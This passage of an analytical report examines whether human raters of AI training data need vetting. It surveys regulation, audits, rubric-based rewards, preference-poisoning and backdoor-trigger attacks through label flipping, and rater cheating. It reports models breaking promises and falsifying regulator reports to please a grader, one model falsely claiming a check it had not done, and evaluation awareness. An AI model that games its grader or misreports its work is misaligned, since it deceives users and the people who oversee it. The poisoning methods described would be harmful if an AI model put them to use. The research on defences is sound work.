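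In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices explain how they arrived at their reference standard, the labels treated as correct. If clinicians supplied the labels, the maker should report how many took part, their qualifications, the instructions they received, how their opinions were combined, and how much they disagreed. The maker provides this information when it applies to sell the device, so FDA staff can question the labels before patients depend on them. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it can expect questions from the agency.

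The FDA requires the manufacturer to show that it picked suitable radiologists to label scans. Radiologists already need a licence to practise medicine, but the FDA does not license people to label scans. Qualifications therefore matter a great deal, even though the duty rests entirely on the company.

The labels used for testing need particular care. If a device is wrong about ten of 100 scans, and the clinicians who set the reference labels made the same mistake on five of those ten, its measured accuracy would be 95% instead of 90%. This could easily happen if the same clinicians labelled both the training and test scans, since the device would have learned their habits. Random mistakes by the clinicians would usually make the device look worse than it is, which is less dangerous.

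Transport has comparable provisions, although they are newer and less binding. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the aviation agency EASA expects applicants to ensure the quality of labelled data. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI in road vehicles from the same year, treats annotation quality as part of managing a dataset safely, but neither document creates a licence for annotators.

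These precedents apply only partly to chatbots. A biopsy can often show whether a radiologist was right, but no test can show which of two polite answers is better. The FDA's questions about instructions, qualifications and disagreement would still make sense for preference labels, and a developer could answer them from records it probably already has.

### Paperwork and audits

Companies can meet organisational duties on paper without changing how the work is done. The ODI warns of "transparency washing", in which companies appear open without becoming more accountable, and fears that the Code's loosely worded text boxes could lead to it. The Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves, so no outside inspector will check those systems before they go on sale. Chinese police made a similar complaint after their 2026 inspections.

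Early experience with the public summaries supports the objection. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ for usefulness. The lab's preliminary list also had 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it found none. Small developers did much better, and the French company Pleias got the top grade on both of the lab's measures. This makes it hard to blame the template alone, or to argue that good disclosure costs too much. The grades cover the whole summary, most of which concerns matters such as web scraping, so they do not show how well developers described human labelling.

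Penalties may improve developers' summaries, but the labels could stay as bad as they were. A developer that fails to publish a proper summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and AIAL cites a news report that the Commission's AI Office is investigating.

The stronger reply is that an auditor can check the labels directly. The auditor would draw a random sample from the developer's records, hide the original labels and have qualified people label the items again. For labels with a right answer, such as whether a picture contains a cyclist, this gives an estimate of the error rate. If 15 of 300 sampled labels were wrong, the error rate for the whole batch would probably be between about 3% and 8%.

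Preference labels need a different comparison, in which an auditor looks at overall patterns rather than counting each disagreement as an error. If honest raters split 70 to 30 over a pair of answers, two of them chosen at random will agree only 58% of the time, so counting disagreements would produce a 42% error rate for honest work. If the original raters preferred the more cautious answer in 55% of 400 sampled pairs, and a fresh panel did so in 70%, the gap would be far too large to put down to chance. The auditor would then investigate whether the raters had misread the guide, had too little time or had different values.

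An audit in which a fresh panel relabels a random sample of a few hundred items has two main weaknesses. A panel that follows the same faulty guide will reproduce the same faulty labels, so the auditor must also be free to criticise the guide. And the sample will probably miss a saboteur who corrupted a few dozen labels among a million. The audit would work much better against bad instructions and rushed work, which developers and vendors are best placed to fix.

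None of the EU provisions described here expressly requires anyone to relabel a sample. A draft European standard, issued in October 2025 as prEN 18286, might bring such checks closer. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, it turns Article 17 into controls that companies can implement and audit. An auditor could still confirm that a labelling procedure exists without checking any labels. A requirement to report the results of a blind relabelling, done by people whom neither the developer nor the vendor chose, would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork.

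## The case against any special status for raters

A sceptic would say that no single rater matters enough to regulate. Each judgement is one of a great many, developers test models before releasing them, and they increasingly train models on automated scores. A special legal status would therefore burden a large workforce for little gain in safety. No developer or researcher appears to have published this argument in response to a proposed rule, but developers' papers and system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models) contain much of the evidence for it.

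A railway signaller can kill people within minutes by sending two trains onto the same track, but a rater who picks the worse of two answers has almost no effect. In the earlier example of 100 raters, reversing one label moves the fitted gap only from 0.85 to 0.80. A real reward model also learns from many other comparisons, and the developer still has time to notice a fault before release.

The burden would be large by comparison. Mercor alone has more than five million experts in its network, so giving each a one-hour test would take more than five million hours, and many would be qualifying for work that could hardly hurt anyone. Developers can get some of the same protection by giving important items to several raters, which needs no new law. If a rule made human ratings slower and more expensive, developers would also have another reason to replace them with a model's ratings, and fewer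 people would look at what the model writes.

How convincing this is depends on how much human rating still matters in 2026 and on how well testing works.

### Ratings that no longer come from people

The move away from human ratings began several years ago. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) traces it from 2022 work on human preferences and AI feedback, through DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model trained partly on tasks a program could check, to recent methods that score open-ended answers against a written guide. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a calculation is correct, so nobody has to rate those answers. Advice, essays and research reports are harder to check, and developers traditionally relied on raters for them.

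*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's technical report on its own models, describes a way to train without most of those raters. DeepSeek scores easily checked tasks with simple rules or test cases. For other tasks, it has dropped the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human labelling. Instead, the model being trained also acts as the grader, using data built around scoring guides, and training improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek reports better performance from this method with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". In describing the method, it does not give a number for "minimal" or identify who writes the guides.

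Anthropic has trained Claude on written principles since 2023. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the company says it gives the latest version, a long document about the values it wants Claude to have, "an even more central role" than the earlier ones had. It also says that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce data Anthropic can use to train later versions, including conversations, model answers and rankings of possible responses. These rankings do the same job as preference labels.

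According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic data for the new model, and more specialised models may have written examples for purposes including safety. This suggests that models now write examples that annotators might once have written, though it doesn't show who rated the answers.

### What developers still buy from people

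Anthropic, the company most closely associated with AI feedback, still uses human raters. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it hires workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". These workers choose between answers, judge whether answers are safe, and try to provoke the model into misbehaving.

OpenAI's documents also provide evidence that ordinary rating continues. The GPT-5.6 system card lists information from "human trainers and researchers" among its sources of training data. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI and its vendors created data for a wide variety of tasks, and OpenAI mentions "experienced professionals" who supplied examples of real office work. Project Lily is further evidence of continued rating.

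None of these documents gives the share of the training signal that comes from people, and it can't be worked out from spending figures. Mercor took in $614 million in half a year, and Bianet reports that some experts earn $150 an hour or more. But a developer could spend $150 on one hour of a lawyer's work on a scoring guide, which might produce no preference labels, or on ten hours of comparisons by a rater at $15 an hour, which might produce hundreds. Vendors' revenue could therefore rise while the number of human labels fell. The spending does show that developers still think some human judgement is worth buying, even though they could save money by using only models.

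The sceptic is therefore probably right about the direction of change, but nobody outside the companies can say how far it has gone. The change also supports the sceptic's case less than it might seem to, because some of the remaining work has a wider effect than a single label.

### One guide, thousands of ratings

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the criteria in a scoring guide into four types (essential, important, optional and pitfall) and gives each criterion a weight. An essential criterion covers a critical fact or safety check, and an answer that omits it is invalid. For a question about chest pain, an essential criterion might require advice to call an ambulance, while an optional one might reward brevity. A judge model checks each answer against the criteria, and the result becomes the reward.

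*Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment with 402 prompts, for which experts had curated an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each, or about 3,000 in total. Four-fifths of the prompts supplied the reward for an entire training run, which went through them five times, and the automatic judging cost about $12. If the model wrote eight answers to each prompt on each pass (an assumption for illustration), the judge would have applied each criterion 40 times and made about 96,000 decisions in total, and one wrong criterion would have led it to misgrade up to 40 answers.

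That is more influence than one preference label has, but it is confined to one prompt. Serious damage would require a recurring mistake, perhaps because one expert misunderstands a subject and writes guides for hundreds of prompts about it. The guides also had a modest effect in this small run, where the average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass and then declined.

A single rule can have a much larger effect if it applies to many prompts, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to offer a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later checked, that reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times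 as many per response as the rest of its output.

The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward had never applied to those answers. Some answers containing goblins also ended up in the examples for supervised fine-tuning, which probably reinforced the habit in later models. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but flattery or false confidence could presumably spread in the same way if a reward slightly favoured it.

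OpenAI doesn't identify who designed the Nerdy reward, and the designer may well have been an employee. A rule that covered only contractors could therefore miss the people with the most influence. Covering every rater instead would mostly regulate people who have very little influence.

The sceptic can also reply that models are taking over from people in writing scoring guides. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on 1,204 health prompts using guides that another model had written and refined. In tests on 500 new prompts, its guides produced better scores than those of the strongest rival method at every checkpoint. But the tests scored answers against guides written by experts, so human judgement still determined what counted as a good answer, even though it did not supply the reward in training.

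Human ratings can also enter at an earlier stage. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write grading guides, and rewards it when a guide ranks people's preferred report above the one they rejected. The trained model can then write guides for questions no rater has seen. A bias in the raters' comparisons could therefore affect many guides, each of which would be used to grade many reports.

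The same technique suggests a way to manage the risk without licensing anyone. Before training on a guide, a developer could check whether it ranks a set of trusted examples correctly. This seems worthwhile because *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that generated guides often miss relevant qualities, mix several qualities together or favour the wrong answer. The check would work whether a doctor, a student or a model wrote the guide, while an examination for human authors would not cover guides written by models.

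The choice of judge model also matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with each of five judges and got substantially different scores. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a model that writes research reports, found that the quality of the guide often mattered more than the strength of the judge, but that finding concerns agreement with human experts, not the model that results from training. Developers choose the judge, so no rule about raters would affect that decision.

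The case against giving special status to everyone who compares answers is strong. It is weaker for people who write rules that a model will apply thousands of times, though even then it may be better to regulate the rules than the people who write them.

### Models that side with the grader

Grading rules would matter even more if models learned to follow them against the developer's wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

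A model that aims to please its grader normally behaves like one that aims to do what its developer intends, because the grader usually rewards what the developer intends. The researchers separated the two by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developer preferred. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described OpenAI's grader as rewarding finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty. They trained the second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then took the same test, so a difference in behaviour would show whether the model followed the grader's preference or the leadership's.

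In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

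The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents, so most of the difference came from the other copy, which broke far fewer promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

The researchers also tried preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it is less likely that they had simply become more responsive to the documents in general. However, the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

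The evidence that this tendency grows as reinforcement learning continues comes from one run of one model family. In two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, versions that had learned in training to cheat on coding tests generally sided with the grader more than the originals did. On one style preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Most of the study's tests were short coding tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure. The results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to follow its grader, but they do not establish how common this is or whether later safety training removes it.

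The study shows even less about raters. The grader in the documents was an automated program that scored code, and the researchers did not test whether models follow the preferences of human raters. They also did not examine who writes real grading rules, which could be an employee, a contractor or another model. If a model puts the grader's preferences ahead of its developer's, a mistake in the grading rules becomes more serious, and stating the right values elsewhere may not correct it. That is a reason to check grading rules carefully, but not a reason to vet people who compare answers.

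### What testing before release can catch

Testing appeals to sceptics because it can find a fault without anyone knowing which label caused it. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and experts read hundreds of them. It also used a model to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. The clearest worrying pattern was that Claude tended to give confident final answers that its own reasoning didn't support. In one case, it guessed the answer to a puzzle about folding a cube, then told the user that it had checked how the diagonals lined up.

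Raters who prefer confident answers could in principle cause such a habit, though Anthropic does not trace it to them, and most of the cases involved mathematics. The review still found the habit, and when a fault is this common, a developer can retrain the model without identifying the people who introduced it.

Rare faults are much harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model continued 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for the previous model. If a fault affected one task in 1,000, a test of this size would probably contain about 54 examples. If it affected one in 100,000, there would be a 58% chance of seeing none. Testers can improve those odds by designing tests for a particular fault, but only for faults they have already thought of.

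OpenAI had not been checking how often its models mentioned goblins, and it first saw the pattern clearly after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar, and a researcher suggested including the creatures in a check of its verbal habits. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The company found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 for coding, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. Testing worked better once people knew what to look for, but by then the fault had passed through several releases.

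Auditors can practise finding faults of this general kind on a model released by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025). It is a copy of one that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in the reward models used for RLHF, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams had investigated the original, and methods from that exercise informed later audits of real models.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. The model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned (reliably acts as its developers intend). Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model which follows its grader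 may do well on safety tests because it has worked out what they reward.

As with medical devices, tests can also repeat the mistakes in the labels. This can happen, for instance, if the people who choose between answers and the people who judge safety follow the same mistaken instruction. Anthropic says that, except where marked, its alignment tests do not share prompts, tools or detailed scenarios with training. This separation helps show whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it would not expose a wrong standard that both groups had accepted.

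The sceptic's argument from testing is therefore strongest for frequent faults that testers look for, which probably include many caused by hurried or poorly briefed raters. Testing protects much less well against faults that appear only after an unusual prompt, and a saboteur would have most reason to plant such faults.

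## Could a few dishonest raters change a model?

A few dishonest raters probably couldn't change a large model much by reversing labels alone. In experiments where reversed labels changed a model, they usually made up at least several per cent of the data. The attacker could also usually choose which labels to reverse from the whole dataset, which an ordinary rater cannot do. People who write prompts or example answers can do more harm with less data. Sabotage is the best argument for background checks, so the case for checking a given contractor depends on which of these things they can do.

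Almost every rater can flip labels, which means choosing the worse answer on an assigned item and changing nothing else. Some contractors also write prompts, example answers or scoring guides, so they can add new material to the training data. Raters may also work together, or one person may control several accounts. Researchers tend to give their simulated attackers more access, such as a view of every comparison in the dataset or a copy of the model trained on honest labels. A contractor who rates answers through a dashboard sees only a small part of the data.

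### Flipping labels

The damage depends partly on the share of labels that dishonest raters handle. If 1,000 raters split a dataset equally, reversing 5% of its labels would take 50 raters who reversed every label they gave, or 500 who reversed a tenth of theirs. Five raters who reversed every label would affect only 0.5% of the dataset. But on a project with 20 raters, one person could reverse 5% of the labels, and some specialist subjects may have no more raters than that.

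Randomly reversing a small share of preference labels does fairly little to a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed a random share of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on it. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved only when the share reached about 16% for a small model (86 million parameters) and 33% for a larger one (2 billion). A developer might not notice smaller shares, since reversing 10% of the labels cut the small model's accuracy at picking preferred answers by only 0.9 percentage points. The effect also depended heavily on where the reversed labels were. Reversing 30% of the labels in one part of the dataset nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing 30% in another left it largely intact.

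A deliberate attacker would try to exploit such differences. In *RLHFPoison*, an early test of this, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) flipped 5% of the preference labels used to train a small open model, LLaMA-7B, to be harmless. They wanted it to write longer answers, which cost more because many services charge by length. The attacked model gave a longer answer than the honestly trained one on 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% when the labels were chosen more crudely. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% under the cruder attack, so the more effective attack was also harder to spot. In another test, the researchers raised the frequency of exclamation marks from 1.7% to 76.3%.

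A contractor could flip labels as Wang and colleagues assumed, but couldn't search the whole dataset for the best ones to flip. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their attack as a worst case. Their figures are best read as an estimate of what someone with inside access could do by flipping 5% of the labels.

Making a model harmful may take more flipped labels than making it give long answers. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) attacked three models of about seven billion parameters that they trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. When they flipped labels without changing the prompts, reversing a chosen 25% of the data made a model about as harmful as reversing 50% at random. They chose the labels using a copy of the model trained on clean data. A contractor would normally have no such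 copy, and practising on another model might not help much, because the most influential examples for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models.

More recently, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, proved upper and lower limits on the smallest number of labels an attacker would need to flip, assuming the attacker can see all the labels but change nothing else. Large datasets contain many comparisons that teach a reward model much the same thing, so an attacker has several ways to reach the same result and can pick one that takes few flips. Reward models that draw on more features of the text are harder to manipulate.

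Kusaka and colleagues then tried to carry out an attack like that of Wang and colleagues with fewer flips. Starting from a 5% flip rate, they cut the number by between 8% and 30% on two large public datasets. The largest cut came on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, where the attack needed about 5,600 flips instead of 8,040. The attack also became weaker, lengthening one model's answers by an average of 27%, compared with 55% for the original attack. The theory assumes that the developer's training finds the ideal reward model and that the attacker knows how that model is built, so a real rater would probably need more flips than the calculated minimum.

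Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied a simplified form of DPO in which a model's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. In this setting, each flipped label shifts training by a fixed and limited amount, so the number of flips an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to how strongly the honest labels would pull the model away from the attacker's goal. They also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. These conditions broadly hold when single flips have weak effects and push in different directions. A developer could use them to show that a dataset was safe from small attacks, though failing to meet them would not prove that a successful attack was possible.

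Their experiments on real preferences were small, with 50 to 401 comparisons, and the attacker knew all of them. In one, flipping seven of 50 comparisons moved the model close to the attacker's target. But the researchers had built that target from seven flips, so the result shows that an attacker can find an effective set of flips when one exists, but doesn't show how often such a set exists.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one dishonest rater among many can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. The dishonest rater misreports preferences to pull the model towards their own views, which any contractor could attempt. However, the proof concerns a training method that estimates each rater's preferences separately and then combines them, and the rater in its example disagrees strongly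 with everyone else and exaggerates. Standard RLHF pools everybody's labels, which limits one person's influence to roughly their share of the data. The proof therefore shows that some methods offer no guarantee against a single liar, but it gives no reason to expect this outcome on an ordinary project.

### Writing prompts and answers

A person who can add text has much more influence. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr showed that an attacker who both alters prompts and flips labels can plant a hidden trigger, so that a model behaves harmfully only when the trigger appears in a prompt. Pathmanathan and colleagues later got such an effect with DPO by corrupting only 0.5% of the data, about 212 of 42,537 comparisons. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of one attacked model's answers at 3.4 on a scale of one to five, compared with 2.3 when the researchers corrupted the same number of randomly chosen examples.

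The 0.5% figure therefore should not be applied to raters who only choose between answers. *GREAT* (2025), another study of hidden triggers, calls its attacker "annotator-level", but that attacker also changes the prompts and needs a copy of the trained model. A contractor who writes prompts could meet only the first of these requirements.

Label flipping alone can produce a weaker version of the same effect. When Wang and colleagues targeted one common type of question, the model wrote longer answers than the honestly trained one on 70% of those questions and on 54% of the rest. The attack required no new text, but its effect spilled over into other questions, so it was far from a clean hidden trigger.

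Some contractors write prompts and then rate the model's replies. Users of a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can do the same. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one such person could change how a seven-billion-parameter model answers everyone else, if the developer trains on the feedback. The model learned invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits from hundreds of interactions, even though the attacker could not write its answers.

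To test how much false information this kind of training can teach, the researchers also put 200 corrupted examples directly into a set of 2,000. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check of its abilities would have missed the change. However, a contractor could not insert examples so directly, and one person would normally control much less than a tenth of the data.

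How far this result applies to big developers depends on whether changing a model takes a fixed number of bad examples or a fixed share of the dataset. Hillel and colleagues cite 2025 research in which the number mattered and the share did not. Yang, Xu and Lai cite a theoretical study of preference data in which the number of bad comparisons needed grows in proportion to the dataset. If 200 bad examples are enough in a set of 2,000, a set of two million might need the same 200 or 200,000. One contractor could write 200 examples in a few weeks but never 200,000. The two findings concern different kinds of training, and somebody would have to test preference data at a realistic scale to settle the question.

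Annotators can also write dishonest example answers for a model to copy. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which corrupting a small fraction of the examples led models to insert advertisements or refuse too many requests. A reviewer may well notice an advertisement in the example answers, but insecure code is harder to spot.

A developer can reduce these risks by having one contractor write a prompt and another rate the answers, without vetting either. Neither could then carry out the attack that Hillel and colleagues describe without the other's help. Where splitting the tasks isn't practical, background checks are more useful for people who write prompts than for people who only compare answers.

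### Several raters per item

Giving each item to several raters protects well against scattered dishonesty. Suppose 5% of raters are dishonest, the developer assigns items at random from a large pool, and honest raters always agree on the right answer. With three raters per item, the dishonest ones win the vote if at least two of the three are dishonest, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725$$

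or about 0.73%. With five raters, at least three must be dishonest, and the probability falls to about 0.12%.

| Raters per item | Chance that dishonest raters win | Wrong labels in 10,000 items | Judgements the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 500 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.73% | about 73 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 0.12% | about 12 | 50,000 |

Using three raters per item instead of one removes about 85% of the bad labels but triples the cost. A developer could save money by using extra raters only on items where a wrong label would do the most harm. Many developers may not use extra raters at all, since Wu notes that the standard method implicitly treats one judgement per comparison as enough. With only one rater per comparison, the 5% of raters who are dishonest produce 5% of the labels.

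These figures already assume that all the dishonest raters want the same wrong answer. Collusion removes the protection when it lets them rate the same items. If a vendor gives each item to a team of three and 5% of the teams are dishonest, 5% of the labels are wrong again, and the developer has paid three times as much for them. This can also happen on an open marketplace where workers choose their own tasks, or if one person runs three accounts. Random assignment and a basic identity check make this harder. China's rule that a second person must approve each safety annotation also depends on the two people being independent.

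The calculation does not hold for items where honest people disagree, which are common in preference data. Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer answer A, and every dishonest rater votes for B. If 5% of raters are dishonest, B's chance of winning rises from 30% to 33.5% with one rater per item, and from 21.6% to 26.1% with a majority vote of three. B is less likely to win with three raters, but the dishonest ones raise its chances by slightly more, because they need only one honest rater to agree with them. When one of the three is dishonest and the other two are honest, B wins 51% of the time. Raters who agree in advance to favour a certain kind of answer could therefore have some effect on close calls without arranging to rate the same items.

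Another reason for caution is that when Kusaka and colleagues ran tests on artificial data, having several labels for each comparison barely changed the share of labels an attacker had to flip. But they trained on all the labels instead of taking a majority vote, and their attacker could choose which labels to change, a choice that random assignment takes away from a rater.

### Catching dishonest raters and limiting the damage

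When several raters label the same items, a developer can look for people who disagree with the others too often. Suppose honest raters match the majority on 90% of clear-cut items. A rater who reversed one label in ten would match it on 82%, and about 130 shared items would normally be enough to show the difference. A rater who reversed one in 100 would match it on 89.2%, and showing that difference would take more than 12,000 shared items. The second rater would probably go unnoticed, but even if all 1,000 raters on a project behaved that way, they would corrupt only 1% of the labels. A few raters therefore can't reverse labels rarely enough to go unnoticed and still corrupt 5% of the dataset, the level used in most of the experiments, unless together they label a large part of it.

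Something similar works on a large scale outside AI training. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tests a reliability score for people who rate the notes that volunteers attach to misleading posts on X. The researchers corrupted 1,000 of 172,780 active raters, making them vote by ideology, vote at random or call every note helpful. Their average score fell to 0.475, compared with 1.001 for the others. When one corrupted rater was compared with one honest rater, the corrupted rater scored lower 96% of the time. With so few corrupted raters in the pool, though, a cut-off that caught most of them might still flag many more honest raters than corrupted ones. The corrupted raters also acted separately, so the result doesn't show that the score would catch a coordinated group.

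Coordinated manipulation is also the hardest kind to defend against when models do the rating. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) found that taking the median score, or dropping extreme scores before averaging, reduced the effect of several kinds of manipulation, but coordinated low scores still did the most damage with every method tested. Replacing human raters with models would therefore not remove the problem if an attacker could influence several of the models.

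Filtering out suspicious data has a mixed record. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons that fitted the training worst. This cut the share of longer answers from 73% to 65%, but harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%, probably because the filter also removed useful safety examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that methods for detecting corrupted images in computer vision did not separate bad comparisons from good ones. Wu could detect random flips of even 10% of labels by comparing reward models with ones trained on clean labels, but developers usually have no labels they know to be clean.

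Another approach is to change the training so that bad labels matter less. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) compared several methods on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. It describes this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. The table shows how much each trained model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean labels.

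| Training method | Random flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 1.079 |
| Dropping the comparisons whose reversal could matter most | 0.039 | 0.335 |
| Dropping them and limiting how far the model can move | 0.092 | 0.118 |

The correction for random errors removed about three-quarters of the damage from random flips but almost quadrupled the damage from the targeted attack. It assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and a saboteur deliberately breaks that assumption. A developer that corrects for careless mistakes this way could therefore be more exposed to dishonest raters.

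The combined method in the last row did best of these four against the targeted attack, but it also changes a model when nobody has attacked it. In a smaller test on three datasets, where the researchers flipped only 5% of the labels, every version that limited the model's movement ended up at least twice as far from the clean result as ordinary DPO with no defence. For a developer that expects dishonest labels to be rare, these defences may be worse than doing nothing. The experiments used a simple model trained on fixed text features, so the numbers could be quite different for a full language model.

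Kleine Buening and colleagues instead try to remove the incentive to lie. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and uses the median, so exaggerating gains a rater little. As the number of raters and labels grows, the result approaches the best available model, but only under restrictive assumptions, including that each rater has judged a wide enough range of examples. They prove that without such assumptions, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only a fraction of the best possible average satisfaction among raters, which is a tenth when there are ten raters. The proof borrows from voting theory, where a rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or choose between two fixed options. To use the median method, a developer also needs to know who gave each label, which is another reason to keep good records.

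### Whether it has happened

None of these studies documents a rater sabotaging a commercial model. Their attackers are all simulated or theoretical. Some raters do cheat, for instance by having a chatbot do their work, but they do it to earn money faster, not to change how the model behaves.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that sabotage is rare. A dishonest label looks the same as a mistaken one, and a developer that removed a suspicious rater would have little reason to announce it. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. A few hundred deliberately reversed preferences would be much harder to find.

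The absence of known cases is stronger evidence against large, crude attacks than against small, subtle ones. Wang and colleagues' cruder attack nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and a developer would probably notice a change that large in its own testing.

Sabotage by employees is a separate problem and is better documented. In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project, and that its commercial models were unaffected. The intern had direct access to the training, so the case is weak evidence about what a contractor could do by choosing between answers on a dashboard.

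## Errors by honest, careless and misled raters

Ordinary failures probably do more damage to AI models than sabotage, because they are much more common and some push many labels in the same direction. No study appears to compare the two directly. Some raters cheat to earn money faster, and some judge subjects they don't understand. Honest raters disagree with one another, and a model can learn to write wrong answers that convince even careful people. Background checks would stop only part of the cheating, and examinations would mainly help with raters' lack of knowledge.

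### Cheating for pay

On some platforms, people work through accounts registered to someone else. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed on Facebook and WhatsApp as buyers and sellers of these accounts. The platform Outlier pays more in rich countries, so a worker in Kenya can earn more through a Canadian or Spanish account. The account's owner supplies the identity documents, and the worker uses a residential proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from a home in the right country. One Kenyan worker said he got half the pay from a Canadian's account, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

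Outlier replied that everyone must pass an identity check and that it deactivates suspicious accounts as necessary. The investigation doesn't show how many accounts are shared. The reporters paid $100 for an account that never arrived, so some of the offers are scams.

Labels from a rented account aren't necessarily bad, since the worker may know more mathematics than the account's owner. But sharing accounts weakens examinations, work logs and redundant labelling, because a developer can no longer tell who did the work.

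Spam is more obviously harmful. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises leaked documents about a Scale AI project meant to have subject experts train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. A former manager said that nobody verified the degrees some tasks required, and that 800 spammers once joined the manager's team together. Scale said it removed spam before anything reached customers.

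Academic researchers sometimes publish how much annotation work they discard. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers hired 41 crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. They had to discard the work of 23 of them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The researchers blame inadequate vetting, but a check on identity or criminal records would not have shown who would be inattentive. A short trial task would probably have been better at identifying those workers.

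### Undeclared use of AI

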